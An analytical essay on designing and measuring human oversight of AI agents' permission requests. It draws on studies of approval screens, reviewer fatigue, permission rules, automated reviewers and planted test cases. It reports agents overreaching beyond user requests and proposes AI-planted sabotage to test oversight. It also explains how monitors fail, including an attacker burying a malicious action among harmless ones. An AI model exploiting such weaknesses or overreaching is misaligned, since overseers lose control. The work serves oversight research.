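*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with 4,028 staff and 901,776 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age and clicked to confirm them, while the other had to type the patient's initials, gender and age. Compared with no check, clicking reduced the odds of an error by 16% and typing reduced them by 40%. Typing added 6.6 seconds per session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*. In the emergency department covered by that report, typing took 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for people who knew the system better.

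Both studies counted orders that someone cancelled and soon re-entered for a different patient. Adelman and colleagues had earlier checked such events and found that 76% were wrong-patient orders. The method misses mistakes that nobody noticed, which may matter most.

The trial is good evidence that people catch more mistakes when they enter information than when they confirm it. But the doctors already knew which patient they meant, so typing gave them a chance to notice a mismatch. An employee who copies "90 days" from one part of the screen to another learns nothing about the logs. Typing would help only if employees had to supply something they know or should find out, such as how long the company needs its records.

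Some improvements to the screen add no work for the approver. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders and reports fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph. The screen could similarly name some of the customers whose logs the agent would delete. An employee who missed the significance of "all regions" might recognise the customer with the disputed invoice.

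### Whether alternatives and editable fields restore choice

An approver who can choose between real alternatives has more control than one who can only say yes or no, but showing alternatives doesn't always keep people from following a wrong suggestion. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who saw an AI's suggestion compared with another option followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw only the case for the suggestion. The researchers think this may be because the other option was even worse whenever the suggestion was wrong.

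People who made their own choice first relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who did not. The AI then explained why its choice was better than theirs, and this may have been persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of judging first. An agent that lists the options it rejected, with its reasons, could have the same effect.

An alternative probably gives approvers more choice only if some of them might prefer it. Showing deletion next to a plan to double the storage budget would give the employee little extra choice. Moving the logs to cheaper storage could be a real alternative, even if it saves less. The agent still decides what to list, so the company could require certain options, such as changing nothing and the cheapest reversible option. I've found no sign in these experiments that such a rule improves decisions.

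Letting approvers edit fields is also common advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "Modify" button, next to "Approve" and "Reject", that opens the action's settings, but it doesn't test the idea. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, compared them with five commercial agents, and found sizable gaps in user control.

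People who can change a value may still not change it well. Defaults steer people even when they are free to pick something else, and the students who could adjust a model's predictions were least likely to correct its largest errors. Leaving the field blank for the approver to fill in, known as active choice, at least removes the influence of a pre-set value. In the organ donation experiment, far more people chose to donate when there was no default than when the default was not to donate.

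A blank field suits questions that the approver can answer or ask someone about. An employee with no idea how long to keep the logs might type any number just to continue. For technical settings, such as how many files to delete at a time, a sensible default is probably better. If the employee changes a setting that matters, the screen should show the new consequences before asking for approval, because a 365-day threshold would delete different logs from the ones the agent described.

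### The storage request, redesigned

The original screen had the summary "removes stale logs, tests pass", a scope already set to "all regions", and an "Approve" button. The table shows what could replace it.

| Element | On the new screen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retention period | "How long does the company need these logs?", with a blank field, before the agent's figure appears | Buçinca and colleagues on judging first and Adelman and colleagues on typing; no test on agents' settings |
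| Original request | "You asked: cut storage costs." | Part of the consequence screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*; no separate test |
| Exact action | "Delete all customer logs older than 90 days, in every region, including backups." | Exact details went with fewer harmful approvals in the same study |
| Combined effect | "No customer logs older than 90 days will remain." | The same study, but the gain over a full log could be due to chance |
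| Gaps | "The agent did not open the retention policy or the list of disputes." | A principle of the consequence screen; no separate test |
| Affected customers | Names of the customers with the most logs to be deleted | Only an analogy with patient photographs |
| Reversibility | "This cannot be undone." | No test; practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they care about this |
| Regions | A list with nothing selected | Research on defaults; no test on agents' settings |
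| Alternatives | Keep everything, or move old logs to cheaper storage, with the cost of each | No evidence of a benefit; one experiment on comparisons found none |
| Pause | "Approve" becomes active after a few seconds | Green and colleagues, though combined with a confirmation |
| Possible answers | Approve, change, refuse this command, or refuse to delete logs at all | None |
| No answer | The agent waits and deletes nothing | None; this is standard advice |

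The retention question comes first so that the employee makes a judgment before seeing the agent's answer. This takes little effort because they only have to say how long the company needs its logs, not work out a whole storage plan. If they enter "365 days" and then see that the agent's plan would delete everything older than 90 days, the conflict is obvious. They may be wrong about 365, but they now have a reason to ask the legal department.

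The screen leaves out "tests pass" because it is irrelevant. It also doesn't ask for a written reason, because the chatbot experiment gives little support for requiring one. Asking the approver about the plan's assumptions might be worth trying, but the list of gaps already includes the two that matter most here.

The approval screen should take the exact action, the combined effect and any gaps in what the agent checked from a record independent of the agent. A recording program can show that the agent never opened the retention policy, but someone has to specify that the policy is relevant. The company would therefore need to decide in advance which documents an agent should consult before it deletes customer data.

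Researchers haven't tested these elements together, and some could interfere with each other. For example, a long list of customers might distract approvers from the warning that the deletion is permanent. The company could compare the new screen with the old one on the same set of sound and faulty requests, then remove elements one at a time to see which ones people need. Even if the screen works, approvers will need minutes to answer it properly, so the company can use it for only a small share of what its agents do.

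## Which decisions should reach a person, and when?

An approver who spends 30 seconds on each of 200 requests a day needs 100 minutes. With only 20 minutes, they can read 40, so the company has to decide what happens to the other 160.

Suppose 2 of the 200 requests each day are harmful, or 20 over ten days, and the approver catches three in four of the harmful requests they read properly. If they read a random 40 each day, they will see about four of the 20 and catch three. If they give every request six seconds and catch 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, they will also catch about three. If the 40 they read each day include all the harmful requests, they will catch 15.

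How closely people review an agent's work already depends on how busy they are as well as on the risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of practitioners said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee described almost giving up on review under pressure to deliver.

### Sorting by harm and reversibility

The value of reading a request is *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the request contains a fault, *d* is the chance that the approver finds the fault if there is one, and *L* is the loss that finding it prevents. When time is short, the approver should start with the requests that have the highest value per minute of reading. *L* is lower for reversible changes, because the company loses only what it spends on restoring what the agent changed, plus any harm that occurs before someone notices.

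The figures below are invented, but they show how the ranking works.

| Action | Chance of a fault | Loss if faulty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete customer logs, no backup | 1 in 200 | $100,000 | $500 |
| Change a setting on the live website, old value saved | 1 in 50 | $500 | $10 |
| Delete debugging logs, no backup | 1 in 100 | $200 | $2 |
| Rename files in the agent's own folder | 1 in 50 | $10 | $0.20 |

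The request involving the customer logs should reach a person first, even though it is the least likely to be faulty. Deleting the debugging logs is irreversible, but it ranks below a reversible change to the website because so little depends on those logs.

The time a request takes to review can change its place in the order. If checking the customer logs takes ten minutes, it uses half the approver's review time for the day and leaves room for 20 shorter requests. If reviews find four out of five faults, checking the logs is still the best use of that time, worth $40 a minute compared with $16 a minute for the website setting.

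Most companies won't have numbers like these, but they can sort decisions by type of action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that a company should explicitly assign some form of oversight to payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and messages to outsiders, though not necessarily the same form for each. For low-risk steps such as moving between web pages, a log and a check afterwards may be enough.

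### When the sorting is wrong

A harmful request that the sorting puts among the 160 never reaches the approver. If 60% of harmful requests are sorted into the 40, an approver who catches three quarters of those stops 45% of all harmful requests. Better training or a better screen could raise this to 60% at most.

One cause of bad sorting is that a command's text may not reveal its effect. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same command in two projects, but a file in each project determines what the command deletes. In one project it deletes only the build files, and in the other it deletes the source code and its whole history. A program that sorts requests by their wording would treat the two alike.

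People may also disagree about what counts as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by coding agents. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was moderate (Fleiss' kappa 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Since the reviewers were one model following different instructions, this is weak evidence of how much real colleagues would disagree.

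Turan also assigned a penalty to each mistake. The penalty is 50 for letting a catastrophic action run, 5 for letting an action run that should have had approval, and 1 for asking about either a safe action or a catastrophic one. If an action is either safe or catastrophic, asking therefore carries a penalty of 1, and running it without asking carries an expected penalty of 50 times the chance that it is catastrophic. Asking has the lower expected penalty once that chance exceeds 2%.

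In hard cases, few actions are clearly below 2%. Turan tested a guard, a program that scores each action and decides whether to ask a person, on the same 125 actions, most of them chosen to be ambiguous or misleading. To catch every dangerous action, the guard had to stop nearly every safe one too. With errors weighted this way, the best policy was to ask about almost everything, which assumes a reviewer who never gets tired.

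### If the approver gets tired

Turan then simulated a reviewer who does. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews they can do before fatigue sets in. With *C* = 25, they make no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then lose two percentage points with each further review until they catch only 20%.

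| Reviews before fatigue | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, asking the reviewer to approve every action is less safe than letting some run without review. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. With *C* = 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of getting past the reviewer. With a guard that sends 26%, the attacker needs about 100 before the chance rises above zero. These figures cover only the reviewer's mistakes, and a guard that sends fewer actions may also let the malicious one run without review.

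Turan's reviewers were simulated. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve and says the result follows from it. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but they caught about 17% at the start, whereas the simulated reviewer starts at 100%. If people miss most dangerous commands even when fresh, giving them less to review will help much less than the table suggests.

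### Approving the plan or approving each action

A company can also save employees' attention by asking them to approve one plan rather than many separate actions. An employee who reads "delete old logs" in a plan can ask for the logs to be archived instead, before the agent has done any work. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so many of them do use this chance to object.

However, a plan omits most of the details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the values the agent fills in later. For example, the plan might mention only "old logs", and the agent might later set the cutoff at 30 days when it writes the command. Agents also depart from their plans. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, about a third of planned steps were missing from the log or out of order.

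*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of involvement with 248 people and an agent that handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each action before it ran, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

| | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
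|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan, agent often picked the wrong itinerary) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Human involvement made no reliable difference overall, because it helped with some tasks and hurt with others. Editing could fix a flawed plan, but people also damaged plans that had been fine. Checking the agent's actions helped most when the plan was sound but the agent carried it out badly.

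People had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. On the three tasks that started with a flawed plan, no group was right more than 27% of the time about whether to trust it. Even with a top-rated plan, 235 of 717 tasks went wrong, nearly half of those 235 because the agent filled in a wrong value.

The agent used GPT-3.5, which is now years out of date, and current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes. The participants also worked on tasks someone else had set and couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current products. But even with a better model, a plan can't show a mistake the agent hasn't made yet.

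Chen and colleagues found no supervision strategy that was best on every measure. Plan-based supervision made problematic actions rarer, but it did not improve people's ability to stop them as much. Their interviews suggest that having a "stop" button wasn't enough, and that people stepped in when a risky moment seemed to need their judgement. A person who has approved the storage plan may see the deletion command as a formality, even if it includes the backups.

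Putting the exact values in the plan could combine the two. The employee would approve "customer logs, older than 90 days, Germany only, not the backups", and the harness would ask again only if the command differed. This would take one of the day's 40 readings instead of ten. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a different compromise, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. Reviewers can then judge related actions side by side, provided nothing irreversible has happened yet.

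### Rules that people write in advance

A standing rule can settle many requests at once. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people without a software background can protect themselves with such rules. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond the request, which the paper calls overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

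One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the person. The third group first set a rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it. All other actions ran automatically.

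| | Asked every time | Model decided when to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked every time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most necessary actions.

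The rules settled few decisions in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Across the 35 people, the assistant attempted 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to approval prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

The rule writers had weaker protection because they approved a larger share of their prompts than the first group did, and this was true for each of the seven actions. Choosing "ask" doesn't by itself explain the difference, since the first group had to answer a prompt for every action. If the rule writers had approved 40.3% of their prompts, as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group.

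Yan's data can't show why. People who would have refused may have chosen "never", leaving more willing people to answer the prompts, but that can't explain the gap in total blocking, which includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, or took a prompt as a sign that their rules were working. Some people in this group joined later and weren't randomly assigned, but the gap was just as large among those who joined at the start.

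In the group where a model chose which actions needed approval, people were asked about all seven overreach actions and only three necessary ones, which cut the number of prompts by almost half. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach, so getting the right requests to a person doesn't ensure that the person will refuse them. The study couldn't show much about fatigue, though, because participants saw at most 18 prompts in about eleven minutes.

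An assistant can overreach without causing harm. Nearly everyone let it call the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have been glad of the $12 travel insurance. The day was also fictional and involved no real money or messages. Still, people sometimes approved actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. In 56 cases, someone had said this about a type of action, chose "ask" as the rule for it and then faced the prompt. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

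The rule "ask before deleting" postpones every decision about deletion. A company could instead write "never delete customer logs less than a year old, delete debugging logs after 30 days, and ask about the rest", which would leave only the unusual cases for a person. Yan suggests showing people examples of the decisions that would come back to them before they choose "ask". Yan also suggests turning repeated approvals into narrow rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient.

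A rule can also be too broad. When Claude Code's automated reviewer is on, it ignores rules that let any Python program run, according to Anthropic.

Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort 120 tools by their names and descriptions. With that sorting, a "never" rule for a type of action would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending the model's uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised the wrongful stops to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the model was confident about them, so they were not sent to a person.

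### The case for an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer can check all 200 requests, including the 160 that the approver has no time for. In Anthropic's experiment, automated review blocked 89% of dangerous commands. The company first used it in its coding agent, and in October 2026 announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans.

Developers can also fix an automated reviewer's mistakes for everyone at once. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A training course for human approvers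 probably wouldn't achieve as much in two weeks.

False alarms may do little harm if the agent can carry on. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors that watch another agent and can step in at checkpoints. The two best, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, brought net gains of 29.1 and 27.5 points. One of the weaker supervisors interrupted 8 of 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, but the agents usually still finished the task. An unnecessary prompt to a person, by contrast, uses up one of the 40 readings.

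### The case against

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates on some kinds of request. Ji and colleagues' 81% miss rate came from AmPermBench, a set of 128 vague requests. The reviewer did worst on clean-up tasks, where it missed 92.9% of unauthorised actions. A request to "cut storage costs" could easily lead to a clean-up task, though Anthropic has changed the reviewer since the test.

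A reviewer that reads only text also can't tell the two identical "clean" commands apart. Wu and colleagues built a system, Caper, that judges a command by its effects. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command in the workspace with the network switched off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. In one case, Caper blocked a script that was supposed to check a project's software components but read a file of passwords and tried to contact outside addresses.

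Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks from another benchmark with a broader mix of dangers, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with existing systems. Having a model predict a command's effects reduced harm but not false blocks, while observing the actual effects reduced both.

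The 102 tasks favor Caper because the team designed them so that reading the command wouldn't reveal the harm. The version of Claude Code's reviewer in the comparison also ran on a different company's model, so its results may not match those of the real product. Still, the results are a good reason to check a command's effects wherever a company can safely run it first.

An AI reviewer may also share the agent's mistakes. Anthropic describes Claude as making permission decisions on the user's behalf, so similar models propose and judge each action. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions and the reviewer misses 11% of them regardless of cause, so 11 get through. If 30 of the 100 come from a misreading that the reviewer shares, all 30 will get through, along with about 8 of the other 70, for a total of about 38.

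Planted commands and synthetic attacks are a poor test for mistakes that the agent and reviewer share, because the agent didn't choose those actions. A better test would use harmful actions that the agent chose by itself. A company could reduce shared mistakes by using a reviewer model from another developer, or by giving the reviewer information the agent didn't have. Caper gives its reviewer a record of the command's effects, and its team paired an agent from one developer with a reviewer from another.

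None of this supplies the context that only people have. Caper could show that a command deletes 4,000 customer logs, but not that a lawyer needs one of them for a dispute. An employee who doesn't know about the dispute can't supply that context either, so a request needs to reach someone with the relevant knowledge. For customer logs, that could be someone in the legal or fraud department, who may never otherwise see an agent's requests. A question such as "Do you need any customer logs older than 90 days?" would get more useful information from them than a permission prompt showing a command.

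### Undo and delay

Sometimes the company can make the action reversible instead of asking anyone. The agent could move the old logs to a holding area and delete them after 30 days. If *h* is the cost of holding them and *u* the chance that someone notices a mistake in time, the delay pays when

*p* × *u* × *L* > *h*.

If one deletion in 10,000 would destroy records worth $2 million, and people would notice half of such mistakes within 30 days, waiting 30 days before permanently deleting files would save an average of $100 per deletion. The delay takes none of the approver's 20 minutes, and it gives people who never saw the request a chance to object when they can't find a file.

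Yan proposes giving the user a short countdown to cancel a reversible action and a chance to undo it afterwards. This suits renaming files or changing a calendar. But silence counts as approval, as it does with the timer that accepts plans in Jules, so the countdown offers little protection if the user is at lunch. With the holding area, the user can go a month without responding and no harm is done.

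A company can undo changes only to things it controls. Caper keeps the network off during its trial runs because restoring a snapshot can't bring back data that has already left. A snapshot can't reverse a sent email or a payment to a stranger either. Reading private messages is also irreversible, even though it changes nothing on the disk. For these actions, a delay helps only if it comes before the effect, such as holding an email in the outbox for ten minutes.

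A long delay can also create a false sense of safety. If the customer's lawyer first asks for the disputed invoice on day 45, the logs will already be gone, and a month will have passed without anyone at the company thinking to look.

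## How can anyone tell a real approval from a formal one?

If the customer's lawyer asks on day 45 who agreed to delete the logs, the company can show who clicked "Approve" and when. That record is the same whether the employee spent ten minutes or two seconds on the request. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from agent security incidents at three AI companies, calls an approval nominal if a person routinely confirms the agent's recommendation without independently examining its scope, evidence, alternatives or effects. A company can detect this habit only by reviewing many decisions or by asking approvers what they understood.

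### What the company already has on record

The simplest test is to compare review time with the length of the request. People read ordinary prose at roughly 250 words a minute, so a 500-word request takes about two minutes. An employee who approved it after five seconds didn't read it, though they may have gone through the plan with the agent beforehand. A long review time proves much less, because the employee may have left the request open while away from the screen. Checking whether review time rises with length is more useful. Someone who spends six seconds on every request, whether it has 20 words or 2,000, probably isn't reading the long ones.

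Edits show only that the employee considered the setting they changed. Refusal rates have the same weakness as approval rates, and setting a target makes it worse. Approvers who are expected to refuse 3% of requests can meet that target by picking requests at random.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest using figures like these only to decide where to look more closely. They warn that stable figures don't prove good understanding, and that changes in the figures don't prove understanding has been lost.

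### What 20 planted cases can show

A planted case avoids the main difficulty with ordinary records, because the company knows in advance that the right answer is no. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws, then report the percentage that the organisation's oversight detects. A company with a storage agent could plant a request to delete logs that belong to an open dispute, provided the harness blocks the deletion whatever the employee answers.

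Suppose an approver misses 6 of 20 planted cases. The estimated catch rate is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, but with so few cases luck plays a large part. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 14 out of 20, it runs from 48% to 85%. The table shows how it narrows if the approver keeps catching 70%.

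| Planted cases | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

If an approver catches 14 of 20 bad requests and doesn't also refuse most sound ones, that is enough to show they aren't a rubber stamp. Someone who refused 3% of requests at random would almost never catch that many. But 20 cases are too few to show whether the approver meets a standard of, say, catching 80% of bad requests. If their true catch rate is 70%, the company needs about 137 cases for an 80% chance of showing that they fall short, at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish an approver who catches 70% from one who catches 80%, it needs almost 300 cases for each.

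An approver who reads 40 requests a day, one in 50 of them planted, would take about eight months to see 137 planted requests. By then the agent will have changed, and perhaps the approver's job too. Ten approvers together would see that many in about three and a half weeks. So for most companies, planted requests are useful for testing a team or a screen, but only a crude test of one person.

Tests with planted mistakes also cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant. If none of the test writers knows about the disputed invoice, the approver's catch rate won't include mistakes of that kind.

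### Why people miss rare targets

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

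Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate two possible causes of the misses. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell targets from everything else, but it raised the amount of evidence they demanded before reporting one. This second effect was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though the true effect may be smaller because less precise studies tended to report more extreme results. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices.

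An approver can miss more harmful requests without becoming any worse at telling them from sound ones. Suppose harmful requests look two standard deviations more suspicious than sound ones on average. An approver who sets the threshold for refusal halfway between the two averages catches 84% of harmful requests and refuses 16% of sound ones. If they raise the threshold by one standard deviation, they catch 50% and refuse about 2%. With 10 harmful requests in 1,000, this cuts their total mistakes from about 159 to 28, so it may feel like an improvement, but they now miss five harmful requests instead of one or two.

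The effect can be severe for the rarest targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A company's worst approval requests could easily be that rare.

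Haste explains some of these misses. According to Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, people adapt to rare targets by answering faster, and can often catch their own mistakes if they can correct their last answer. Letting approvers undo a click for a few seconds might therefore help. But haste can't be the whole explanation, since many attempts to stop people missing more targets when they are rare have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including a forced delay before answering and feedback on which parts of the image people hadn't looked at. Filming people as they searched improved their detection overall, but they still missed more when targets were rare.

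This is a reason to be careful with experiments in which half of the requests are harmful, such as the 80-volunteer comparison of approval screens. The change in Wolfe's experiment amounts to raising the threshold for flagging something by about 0.95 standard deviations. The same shift would lower the best catch rate in the volunteer study from 76% to about 40%, and it would also lower the false refusal rate.

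The 40% figure is only a rough guide, because reading a request differs from searching a picture. Approvers also rarely learn straight away whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people have counted more things as targets when targets became rare. But an approver who goes months without hearing of a problem is getting a kind of feedback, and most of it suggests that approving was fine.

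### False threats at airports

Airports have had this problem for decades, because hardly any passengers carry bombs. Many use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. The screener then finds out whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average catch rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

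The 88% may overstate the screeners' skill. When 51 of them rated 600 of these images, they judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. Planted approval requests could have the same weakness if, for example, they all involve customers with made-up names or always arrive on a Monday.

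Planted targets can also improve detection. In an experiment with 102 students, Becker and colleagues mixed 50 planted targets into 250 ordinary searches, of which 10% contained a target. The students found more of the ordinary targets, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that they improved because targets seemed more common, and that planting helped only if the planted targets closely resembled the ordinary ones. A company that plants only deletions may therefore make its approvers better at noticing deletions but not leaked files.

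*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) did find an increase in false alarms. In the study, 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images of blood, with test images mixed in. When half of the test images showed such cells instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

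This benefit complicates measurement. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and the company plants one harmful request in every 50, approvers see harmful requests about 20 times as often as before. The catch rate may be higher during the test than before it, and could fall again once the planting stops.

### Testing staff covertly

It is hard to keep a test secret. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, describes tests, usually run by local staff, in which people tried to carry prohibited items past airport screeners. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse, and officials suspected that screeners had often known about the earlier tests. One small airport had trouble finding people its screeners wouldn't recognise. A company whose managers write the planted requests for their own teams could also get inflated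 results.

Covert tests also take up people's time and can damage trust. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux maintainers patches with hidden flaws, without asking their permission, to see whether review would catch the flaws. The maintainers later barred the university from contributing temporarily, and the researchers withdrew their paper. Employees are even less free than volunteers to withdraw from a test.

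A fairer approach is to tell approvers that the company plants harmful requests, without saying when. This probably reduces accuracy only slightly, and expecting such requests may make people more alert. The company should also be slow to punish approvers for misses. An approver who catches 80% of harmful requests on average will, by chance, miss six or more out of 20 about one time in five. Airports have a strong reason to take a screener off duty after a missed weapon, but a company that has just learned that its approvers miss 30% of bad deletions should probably first examine the approval screen and the workload.

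### Asking what the approver understood

A company can also ask approvers a question straight after they approve, such as "Which countries' logs did you just agree to delete?" If there are four possible answers, people who guess will be right about a quarter of the time. If 70% of approvers answer correctly, the share who knew the answer is about (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 60%. Those approvers took in that fact, but they may not have considered whether the deletion was wise.

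Sabri proposes asking approvers, before they approve, to type a prediction of what the agent is about to do. The test compares the prediction with what the agent actually does, not with the agent's description. An approver who has read only "removes stale logs" will predict a cleanup, and if the agent then deletes every region's backups, the mismatch will be plain. If the agent writes the questions, a compromised agent could steer people away from the problem. Sabri's test is also designed to examine that risk.

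In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for larger pieces of work at AI developers, whose staff accept large amounts of research and code from agents. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain the design, how the code behaves, how it fails and what the results were, without using AI. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field as a whole can't. For each important part, only one person on the team needs to be able to answer.

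The auditors try to judge what people understood when they accepted the work, not what they learned for the meeting. They then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. The unit would lose its authority to release anything if it failed repeatedly.

If auditors choose *n* pieces of work at random and a share *f* would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure, and if 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Fairly few audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they would often miss an isolated one.

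Nobody has yet tried such an audit at a leading AI developer. Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature and propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the developer's. One aim is to see whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. If every team passed, it would be unclear whether the teams understood their work or the audit was too easy. The pilot also wouldn't test whether people who pass catch more faults, which would require cases with planted faults. Auditors who depend on a developer for access or income may hesitate to fail it.

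An audit like this would be excessive for a single permission prompt, but a company could pick a few approved requests each month and ask the approver to explain, without the agent's help, what would have made them refuse.

### A blind second review

In a blind second review, another person judges the same request without seeing the first decision. Agreement between the two proves little, because two people who approve everything always agree. Faulty requests that only one of them refuses are more informative.

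Suppose that over a month the first approver refuses 12 faulty requests and the second refuses 10, with six on both lists. The first caught six of the second's ten, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. That implies about 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20, faulty requests in total. Together the two approvers found 16, so they missed about four. Unlike planted cases, this method uses the agent's real mistakes.

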